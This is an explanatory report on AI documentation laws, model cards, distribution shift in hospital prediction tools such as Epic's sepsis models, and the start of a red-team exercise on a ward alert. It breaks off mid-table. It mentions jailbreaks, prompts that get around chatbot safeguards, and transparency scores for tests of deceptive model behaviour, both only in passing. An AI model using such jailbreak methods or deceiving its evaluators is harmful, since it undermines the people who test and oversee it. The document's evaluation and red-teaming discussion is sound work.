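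*AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings in California were broad and general. They are also hard to reconcile with the European ones. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's Californian disclosure dates the start of its data collection to around 2018, while its European summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a crawling start date of about March 2013. The two dates may refer to different things, but a reader can't tell. California would probably have to use its general unfair competition law to punish a poor summary, and its justice department has asked for money to do so.

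### Reasons, secrets and cost

Fuller lists might not help as much as their supporters hope. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why developers included it, and gives people no way to contest those choices. Developers make the choices as they go along, and the documentation later presents them as an orderly plan. For example, a crawler needs rules for which pages to fetch first, and research Orr cites shows that such rules can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. None of the big laboratories has explained its rules.

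The hospital entry has the same weakness. The company disclosed that it left out short stays but didn't say why. Those records may have been incomplete, or the company may have excluded them to improve its results because the formula did badly on them. Even without knowing the reason, the director can choose not to rely on the alert during a patient's first day. Orr's criticism applies more strongly to web-scale models, where nobody can list the contents and the rules for choosing them are the most informative thing a developer could publish. But a stated reason is harder to check than a list, and developers could easily write flattering ones.

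AB 2013 requires developers to explain why they cleaned or processed their data, so vague answers are partly to blame when those reasons are missing. The European Commission deliberately left such reasons out of its template to protect the precise way providers curate their data. It also excluded data selection meant to make a model more capable.

Developers say these choices are valuable. xAI sued California over its training data transparency law in December 2025 and argued in a later motion that developers spend significant time and money finding good data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, and that the law unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. California replies that it wants only high-level facts about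 a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. CAIDP, an advocacy group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret.

The secrecy argument is reasonable for the exact mix of sources and the design of filters, but much weaker for collection dates, languages or the presence of personal data, which would tell a rival little. Orr also points out that developers facing copyright suits have good reason to say less about what they copied.

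In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI. The duty to publish remains in force.

Cost is a better excuse for small developers than for large ones. The Commission lets smaller companies list fewer web domains, and lets providers of older models declare gaps where recovering the information would be disproportionately difficult. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *MetaGAI* that writing cards by hand cannot keep up with the more than two million models and datasets on sites such as Hugging Face. They tested language models' ability to draft cards and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the people who build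 a dataset to think about its problems while answering the questions.

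## Whether documentation is complete, read and acted on

Researchers have often tallied the contents of model cards and similar documents. They have much less evidence on who reads these documents, and almost none on whether the documents change leaders' decisions.

### What developers leave out

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, looked at 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program then searched each card for keywords that mark the standard sections.

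| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the 100 most-downloaded models' cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had built the model, but far fewer described how well it worked or where it failed, which a buyer needs more. The share of model cards with a training section was also rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

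Even when a card included a section, the section often left out important information. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by topic and found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The true figure is probably higher, since sorting sentences can miss results in tables. Of the sections on uses, 8.1% mentioned uses to avoid.

More recent cards appear more complete. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 cards from Hugging Face and found evaluation metrics in over 90%. But the sample is small and passing mentions counted, so the rise from 15% is weak evidence of progress. About 60% of the cards mentioned out-of-scope uses. The cards also used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, so a hospital comparing two suppliers might have to search each document for the same fact.

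The same researchers scored 50 models out of 100 points. For each item on their list, a program searched the public web, and three language models voted on whether the information it found was detailed, superficial or absent. Information about safety tests was worth 25 points, severe risks such as help with cyberattacks 20, and intended use 10. The exercise cost less than $3. Some large developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The 50 models lost the most points on information about tests for deceptive behaviour, 148 of a possible 200 in total.

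These weights suit chat assistants. An otherwise complete card for the hospital alert would lose 37 points for lacking tests of risks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. Some of the 50 models process images, so they may have lost some of their points for lacking tests that don't apply to them.

A developer's score also depends heavily on what the scorers count. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers of large general-purpose models, gave xAI 14 points out of 100 in the same month that the Atlas put it at about 80%. The Index covers training data, computing power and effects on society as well as safety work. Companies were most secretive about their data, computing power and what happens after their models are released. IBM scored highest, with 95. According to Stanford University (2025), the 13 companies fell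 into three groups, averaging around 75, 35 and 15.

The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Changes in the test may explain some of that fall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and that edition also added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The added companies can't explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, but the new indicators could explain part of it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports on their own models, while the Index team wrote the other six reports.

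Scores like these are better for detecting missing information than for judging the information provided. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) switched to a list of specific questions after it proved hard to judge reliably whether a card described a model's scope accurately and clearly. A developer could get full marks on such a list with detailed but wrong statements.

### Cards written by language models

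Language models could fill some of these gaps with little effort. Mamirov and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues showing that language models can generate model cards and data cards. A language model can collect facts from a research paper, a code repository and a blog post, arrange them under standard headings, and list the fields that are still blank. But it can't find out how the alert performs on surgical patients if nobody has tested it on them. A sentence such as "performance may vary on surgical wards" would fill the field without adding information. This is one form of the trade-off between completeness and faithfulness that Zhang and colleagues measured.

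An older kind of automation worked better because it recorded a measurement. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 seem to have come from two model-building tools that track the carbon emissions of training. Developers only had to leave the tool's text in place. A testing program could similarly copy the alert's test results for each ward straight into the card.

Millions of models are undocumented, but writing time is also a smaller obstacle than that number suggests. For an experiment described below, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 models in about 40 minutes each. At that pace, one person could write cards for the site's 5,000 most-downloaded models in about two years, though running the missing tests would take far longer.

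Writing model cards automatically could also make automatic scoring less useful, because fluent padding may score well when one language model writes the card and three others score whether it is detailed. It is safer for a language model to draft the card from a fixed set of files, linking each statement to its source, and for the developer's head of clinical safety to then check and sign it.

### The repeal of the American rule

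The HTI-1 rule gave the United States a large but uncontrolled trial of whether people read documentation. From January 2025, it required developers to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool. In December 2025, ASTP/ONC (2025), as ONC was then known, proposed dropping the requirement. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, came out in October 2026 and removes the requirement from 28 December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools, or review and update the 31 facts, to keep their certification.

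ASTP/ONC based the proposal partly on reports from software developers that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information while caring for patients. The office knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of the information, or that the rule had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to think hospitals would value the information when deciding whether to adopt a tool.

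When the office issued HTI-1, it also estimated that better choices of sepsis-detection tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now believed that the benefits were not appearing. Developers complained that the rule covered certified software but not the many other companies selling similar tools, and that the burden held back innovation. Finally, a January 2025 executive order required agencies to review rules that followed from the previous administration's AI policy. The office had proposed HTI-1 more than six months before that policy, but acknowledged that the two had similar aims.

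The evidence that nobody read the information is weaker than it seems. The proposal came less than a year after the rule took effect, which is little time to look for savings forecast over ten years. Its claim about clinicians rests on a letter from the EHR Association, whose members sell the software and had to do the work the rule required. The passage cites no survey of hospitals or counts of how often users opened the pages, either of which could have settled much of the question. A hospital that rejected a tool after reading about its training data would also have little reason to announce it.

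The narrower claim that clinicians rarely open a model card during care is plausible. A nurse answering an alarm has to attend to the patient and has little reason to look up the dates of the training records. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the office repeated this claim when it issued the final rule. The office added that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic objects that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

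A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams rather than bedside clinicians. These teams could ask for the 31 facts before a tool went live and later compare the developer's claims with the tool's performance. Hospitals seem to have wanted the information, as TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association disagreed with removing the cards. The LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026), a long-term care technology group, asked to keep them for "algorithm governance and safety". The California Attorney General's Office (2026) wanted transparency that would help regulators enforce the law. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule in general terms and didn't mention model cards.

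The opponents are right that buyers should be the readers. The 31 facts are much more useful to someone deciding whether to buy a tool than to someone responding to an alarm, so low use at the bedside is a poor reason to take them away from buyers. The hospital groups want this information, but their support doesn't show that any hospital refused or restricted a tool because of what it read.

The complaint about uneven treatment is also fair, but it is at least as good an argument for covering the other suppliers. ASTP/ONC said limits on its legal authority stopped it from treating similar products alike. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, which removed 14 certification criteria and revised seven others, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

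American hospitals will now have to ask for the information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic suggests asking again with every model update and recording how often staff override a tool. To show why such records are useful, the blog cites Medicare's trial of AI for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. They therefore approved more than half of the requests the AI had not, a result that a model card written before the trial could not have included.

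### Experiments on readers and writers

Public comments and download counts can't separate the effect of a document from the effects of everything else about a model. Separating them requires an experiment in which some people get the document and others don't. Few researchers have run one, and none of the four experiments covered here involved a leader deciding whether to deploy a system.

Liang and colleagues added cards averaging about 600 words to 42 popular Hugging Face models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. They posted the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards did not change. In the second batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%. In the first batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4%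 in the comparison group.

With so few models, the difference between the batches may be chance. The paper's suggestion that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch isn't convincing, because the second batch went up only a week later and its three weeks also included the holiday. The comparison models went through the same holiday.

Even a clear rise in downloads would be hard to interpret. Some users may have downloaded a model because its card showed that it suited their task, and others because a longer page looked more professional. A good card should also lead some people to decide against using the model. If three children's hospitals chose not to install the alert after reading its card, the card would have been useful but would have reduced downloads.

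*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers et al., 2025) came closer to measuring decisions. In the study, 60 people worked with an AI agent on a fast-paced simulated surveillance mission. One group first read documentation about the agent, another trained alongside it, and the third had no preparation. Those who read the documentation adopted sophisticated team strategies fastest, but they became more cautious, which kept them from high scores. Those who trained with the agent were more willing to experiment, although they felt they understood its inner workings less well.

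So documentation can change what people do, though not always for the better. In the simulation, caution lowered participants' scores. At Hospital B, it might protect patients or lead the director to turn down a useful alert. The participants were operators who had to read the document as part of the experiment, so the result doesn't show what a busy executive would do with a document sent as an attachment.

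Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, studied an earlier point in the process. Boyd gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a problem. The eleven who also had a datasheet opened it, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This is encouraging evidence that engineers will read a document that they are given and that is relevant to their task. But the study mainly measured what participants noticed, and an engineer can mention a problem and still use the data.

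The fourth experiment tested a tool for writing documentation. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* introduced DocML, which prompts data scientists to fill in a model card, particularly its ethics sections, while they develop a model. The paper reported that DocML improved the quality of documentation in a laboratory study with 16 participants. The study did not test whether a buyer would choose differently after reading the better card.

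### Four ways documentation might help

*Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, Center for Democracy and Technology, 2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 studies of their use. It identifies four ways documentation might improve how organisations govern AI: informing people about a system's uses and risks, helping teams work together, prompting ethical reflection, and encouraging good practice.

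There is some evidence that people act on documentation they read. In a laboratory study by Bowers and colleagues, readers learned about the agent and changed their strategies. Outside the laboratory, documents often lack the facts a leader would need, and the HTI-1 episode shows how little anyone knows about who reads them.

There is less evidence on whether documentation helps collaboration. A shared document could help an engineer, a nurse and a procurement officer agree on what the alert is for. Peng and colleagues found material for requirements in existing cards, which suggests how this could work. But none of the four experiments compared teams with and without a shared document.

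Boyd's study is the best evidence that documentation prompts ethical reflection. The evidence is fairly direct, but the study was small and its participants were engineers looking at training data. A director who receives a finished product may be less inclined to reflect, particularly if the hospital has already announced the purchase.

Compulsory fields could improve practice, because a developer who must report results for surgical patients will have to test the alert on some. This is probably the strongest argument for such fields, since it holds even if few people read the results. Voluntary cards don't seem to have had this effect on a large scale. Years after Mitchell and colleagues asked for results by subgroup, Liang and colleagues found that evaluation sections tended to give only overall figures. Comparing tools from before and after HTI-1 could show whether compulsion works better,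 but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Winecoff and Bogen also found practical obstacles, including weak incentives, too few resources and documentation that didn't fit into existing work. A hospital can address the last problem by making the documents part of the decision.

### Recording what the documents changed

At Hospital B, the medical director tries a simple version of this. Before opening the company's documents, the director writes down a provisional decision to switch on the alert for all adult patients on general wards. The director then reads the documents with the head of nursing and the procurement officer, and they record every change to the plan.

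| What they read | Plan before reading | Plan after reading |
|---|---|---|
| The company has tested the alert at only one hospital, where 10% of patients deteriorated | Switch it on in every general ward | Start with a trial on Hospital B's own patients |
| The test included only 20 surgical patients who deteriorated | Treat surgical and medical wards alike | Report surgical results separately, and collect more cases before deciding |
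| The training data left out stays shorter than 24 hours | Show a score from admission | Hide the score for the first 24 hours |
| A lactate test raises the score whatever its result | Keep the current admission tests and change nothing in the alert | Find out who gets the test, and ask the company for an adjustment if everyone does |

The record takes about an hour to make. If the last two columns had matched, the documents would have changed nothing, however complete they were. The record can't prove that the documents caused the change, because the director might have thought of a trial anyway, and knowing that colleagues will look for changes may encourage people to make some. It also can't show that the new plan is better than the old one.

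## How performance changes when conditions change

The medical director now plans a trial at Hospital B because the company's figures come from a different hospital. The director can predict the effects of some differences between the hospitals with simple arithmetic, but the effects of others will show up only in Hospital B's records.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be everything a model receives about a case, such as a patient's readings, and y the outcome it predicts, such as whether the patient deteriorates. P(x) describes how often each set of readings occurs, P(y) how often each outcome occurs, and P(y|x) how likely each outcome is given the readings. For an office spam filter, any of these can change.

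- Inputs change, or P(x). The firm opens a branch in Lyon and starts receiving email in French. A given message is as likely to be spam as before, but the filter now handles many messages of a kind it has rarely met. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- Outcome rates change, or P(y). A spammer gets hold of the firm's address list, and spam rises from 10% of email to 40%. Spam still looks like spam, and real messages look the same too. This is label shift, or prior probability shift.
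- The relation between them changes, or P(y|x). Emails headed "your invoice" used to be genuine, until criminals began to copy them. The same words now carry a different risk. This is concept shift.

The categories overlap. When spam becomes more common, a borderline message is more likely to be spam, so P(y|x) changes as well. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times and much stronger evidence in an epidemic. The paper therefore defines label shift by a constant P(x|y), meaning that sick and healthy patients each look the same as before.

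In medicine, where diseases cause symptoms, concept shift means that P(x|y), the probability of symptoms x given disease y, has changed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of cloudy patches on chest X-rays that doctors would have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might now label as COVID-19. For banks, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) cites a sudden change in the economy or loan policy. Two applicants with the same income and debts may then carry different risks, depending on when they applied.

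### The alert at Hospital B

Hospital B differs from Hospital A in how often patients deteriorate and possibly in its blood-testing practices. The table adds one difference at a time.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B, if only the outcome rate differs | Hospital B, if blood-test habits differ too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| True alerts | 80 | 16 | 10 |
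| Missed patients | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% | 9% |

The middle column shows a change in outcome rates. The alert still catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags 10% of the others, but a smaller share of patients deteriorate at Hospital B, so more of its alerts would be false. About one in seven would be right, compared with almost half at Hospital A.

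The last column adds a change in the relation between readings and outcomes. Suppose nurses at Hospital B rarely order the lactate test that raises the score. The alert then catches only half of the patients who are about to deteriorate, because the rest stay below the cut-off. (False alerts might also fall a little, but the table keeps them at 98 for simplicity.) The number of missed patients more than doubles, even though the share of alerts that are correct drops only from 14% to 9%.

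The company could correct for the new outcome rate without new outcome records if it knows that rate. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the standard method, which uses Bayes' theorem. The odds of deterioration are 1 to 9 at Hospital A and 1 to 49 at Hospital B, so the company multiplies each patient's odds by 9/49. A patient with a 20% risk at Hospital A has odds of 1 to 4, which become 9 to 196, or a risk of about 4%.

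The correction makes the predicted percentages match actual rates, but it doesn't make the alert better at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. If Hospital B kept the 20% cut-off after the correction, only patients who would have scored 58% or more at Hospital A would set off the alert. Nurses would get fewer false alarms but miss more patients.

Lipton and colleagues showed that a developer can estimate the new outcome rate from the model's own outputs. If a share q of Hospital B's patients deteriorate, the alert should go off for 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) of all patients. If it goes off for 11.4%, q is 2%.

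The method fails if P(x|y) has changed. With the different blood-test habits, the alert goes off for 10.8% of patients, and the same equation gives a q of about 1.1%. The company would conclude that 11 patients in every 1,000 deteriorate and that the alert catches 9 of them, when 20 actually deteriorate and it catches 10. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that correction is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same. To find the true rate, somebody at Hospital B has to count the patients who deteriorated.

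### The Epic sepsis models

The best-documented real case is a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by their AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

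In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. About 12% of those alerts were correct.

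Moving to a new hospital explains only part of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

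Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the same model performed much worse when only its early predictions were counted. Across 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, its AUROC was 0.87 using every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 using only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 using only those made before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for it. Some of the drop may be because early predictions use less data, but the model also seems to have relied heavily on signs that staff were already worried, much as the invented alert relies on lactate orders.

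Performance also varied between hospitals in the same network. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine hospitals and a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across three studies. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, among these nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses were more common. One explanation is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

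Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts unplanned moves to intensive care and deaths on the ward, is the closest real counterpart to the invented alert and has a better record. Patel and colleagues calculate a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. But in a study of surgical patients at seven hospitals in one system, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, so a developer's claim that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular buyer. At one cut-off in that study, the index flagged half of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of its alerts were correct.

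Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model using its own past records. It performed better than the original in all four systems. For comparison, they set the cut-off in each system to catch 60% of cases.

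| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The 60% figure also depends on the hospital's blood-testing habits. Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. If those patients count as missed, the share caught at Michigan falls to about 42%.

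In the table, MetroHealth had the least sepsis, yet a larger share of its alerts were correct than at Michigan, because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of its patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. The 14% forecast assumes that the alert separates patients with sepsis from other patients as well at Hospital B as at Hospital A, but the alert might do better if Hospital B's patients are less ill in general.

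Figures from different studies are hard to compare unless the researchers scored predictions in the same way. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the revised model without local adjustment on 31,951 stays in the Tufts system near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were right when they gave each stay a single score, but these fell to 0.62 and 4% when they judged predictions hour by hour, as staff see them. A buyer could mistake a gap like this for distribution shift, even though both results came from the same hospitals and patients.

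As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, according to Wong and colleagues, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Some of those still using the original may have tested it locally and found it good enough, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them first.

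Other kinds of medical AI show similar losses. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data, nearly a quarter of them substantially.

### Holding out a year, a hospital or a group

The hospital stays the company used for testing came from the same hospital and years as its training data, so the results give almost no evidence of how the model would perform under different conditions. Developers can learn more by choosing which hospitals or years to hold out of training and testing the model on those.

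Holding out a period of time is the easiest option. The company could train on data from 2021 and 2022 and test on data from 2023, which would show whether the alert keeps working as treatments and record-keeping change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* with a model that predicts deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. After one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Other changes were harmless, such as a switch to a more sensitive heart test at two hospitals.

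Detecting a shift can depend on the length of the period studied. Comparing the whole COVID-19 period with earlier years showed no shift in Toronto, but two-week windows revealed one in April 2020. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found no week-to-week decline in the performance of Epic's revised model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. That is reassuring, but their study lasted less than six months. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that large changes in the patients during the pandemic forced a widely used sepsis alert out of service.

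Testing a model on a hospital whose records were left out of training shows whether the model depends on one place's patients and routines. In Toronto, models trained at teaching hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did worse at teaching hospitals. So success in one direction is poor evidence of success in the other. The company can't run this test until it has records from a second hospital.

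Breaking down results by subgroup reveals weaknesses that an average hides. At Tufts, the sepsis model wrongly flagged 32% of patients over 69 who did not develop sepsis, but fewer than 1% of those under 34. It caught 67% of cases in the older group and 35% in the younger one, though the younger group had only 54 cases. A hospital with many elderly patients would get far more false alarms than the overall figure suggests.

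Wards can differ as much as age groups. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95% of clinical variables had a statistically significant link to sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 38% did in its intensive care. Some of that difference may come from the number of patients in each group, which also affects significance. The study's machine-learning models maintained their performance across wards better than scores based on fixed rules did.

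### Why equally accurate models can diverge

Suppose the company trains its formula twice on identical records, changing only the arbitrary starting numbers. Both versions catch 80% of the patients who deteriorate at Hospital A. The first relies on the lactate order and the second on falling oxygen levels. These usually occur together at Hospital A, so no test there can distinguish the two versions. At Hospital B, where nurses rarely order lactate, the first version might catch 50% of deteriorating patients and the second close to 80%.

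D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained groups of models for tasks including medical imaging, language processing and prediction from patient records, varying only details such as the random starting point. Models in the same group scored similarly on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests designed to imitate conditions of use.

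Models trained identically on the same data can have different defects, so the data alone does not explain a failure. The same training might have produced a formula that worked at Hospital B, but ordinary test results would have given the company no reason to choose it. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers could steer training towards such formulas without losing accuracy on familiar data.

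They also describe a test that doesn't require data from a second hospital. The company could copy a set of patient records, delete the lactate order from each copy and compare the scores. If the scores fall sharply, the alert depends on a habit of ordering lactate tests that another hospital may not share. The company should repeat the test whenever it retrains the formula, even on the same data, because the new version may rely on something else and earlier results are weak evidence about it.

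### Language models and open-ended chat

The same kinds of shift affect language models when the language, document type or period changes. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite work by Dahl and colleagues in which the reliability of models' legal answers varied between courts, cases and periods. They also note that a model's stated uncertainty can become unreliable when conditions shift.

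When a language model is used in a new setting, some of what has changed never appears in the text it reads. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that existing methods for handling shift account only for variables a model can pick up from the words, and that hidden variables can distort tests. For example, the note "patient comfortable, no further tests" might describe a quick recovery on a surgical ward and end-of-life care in a hospice. A model trained on surgical notes cannot tell which is meant if the note doesn't mention the ward. The paper proposes a mathematical bound on the effect of hidden variables, which developers can also use in training to make a model more robust.

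Users are another source of shift. Mukundan and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual sources. Users left out details, models misinterpreted what they wrote, and users didn't always follow good advice. A test that gives a model a complete, tidy description of a case therefore uses different inputs from those patients will provide.

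Mukundan and colleagues argue that open-ended chat has no settled distribution of inputs to test against. What people type depends on the model's previous answer, the design of the screen and what they have learned to expect, so past conversations can't establish what future ones will be like. They conclude that an average benchmark score can't guarantee performance in the intended use unless someone justifies the link between the benchmark and that use.

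A chat company could sample its millions of real conversations to support a claim about last month's users and model. That claim would be useful but much narrower than "95% accurate". The problem is probably worse for agents, because an agent that sends an email or edits a file changes the material it will work on next.

Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded task can have an input distribution worth testing. If a language model writes the one-line reason under each alert, its inputs are notes from Hospital B's wards, which the hospital can sample. If nurses can also ask the model anything they like, the hospital can test particular scenarios but can no longer state an overall error rate with much confidence.

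### Testing locally, and testing again

A single external test is most useful for rejecting a model. If the alert had failed at a third hospital much like Hospital B, the director could reasonably have rejected it. A pass would be weaker evidence, because results for Epic's models varied so much between hospitals. Patel and colleagues, Wong and colleagues, and Van Calster and colleagues all recommend that hospitals test these tools locally.

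The main objection to local tests is that they are slow. One thousand patients at Hospital B would include only 20 who deteriorate. If the alert caught ten of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 70%, enough to cast doubt on the company's figure of 80%. If it caught 16, the result would be as inconclusive as the company's figure for surgical patients. With 5,000 patients and 100 deteriorations, catching 80 would give an interval of 71% to 87%, just above the 70% threshold for suspending the alert in the company's monitoring plan. The hospital could therefore detect a serious failure fairly early, but it would need longer to confirm that the alert works well enough.

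The director therefore decides to run the alert silently first, recording scores without showing them to nurses. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both tested Epic's revised model this way. A silent run adds no work for the wards, and it avoids a problem that Wong and colleagues faced with a live system. Visible alerts may affect when clinicians order tests and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was.

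A single local test will also go out of date, so the director plans to repeat it whenever the company changes the formula or the hospital changes its blood-test routine, and once a year otherwise. Between tests, software like that of Subasri and colleagues can monitor the model's outputs and warn the hospital of changes without waiting for patients' outcomes. Staff still need to check those outcomes to find out whether the alert has got worse.

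## Red-teaming with unfamiliar inputs

The silent run will test the alert only under conditions that occur at Hospital B during the run. A run from October to March would include no heat wave, and a run on adult wards would include few children or none. Someone has to create such conditions on purpose to find out how the alert behaves in them.

### A red-team exercise at Hospital B

The director brings together a ward nurse, a laboratory technician, an engineer who maintains the patient records and a tester from outside the company. They start by writing down the conditions the company built the alert for. The company's documents list most of them: adults, general wards, recent readings, and lactate tests mainly for patients the staff are already worried about.

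The team then asks how each condition could stop being true. Staff know things that an outside tester wouldn't. For example, the technician knows that the laboratory will replace a machine in the spring, and the nurse remembers that some children spent a night on an adult ward last winter when the paediatric ward filled up.

Next, the team collects or builds cases for three situations and writes down what the alert should do in each, because otherwise they could explain away almost any result afterwards. They run the cases on a copy of the alert that isn't connected to the wards, and then grade each failure. A failure is critical if a patient could come to serious harm before anyone noticed it, serious if staff would probably notice in time, and minor if it is only a nuisance. The team doesn't consider how often a failure would occur when grading it, because they chose the cases themselves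 and can't estimate frequency from them.

| | New laboratory machine | Heat wave | Paediatric ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in conditions | The machine sends results under new codes | Many older patients arrive dehydrated, with fast pulses | Children stay on an adult ward |
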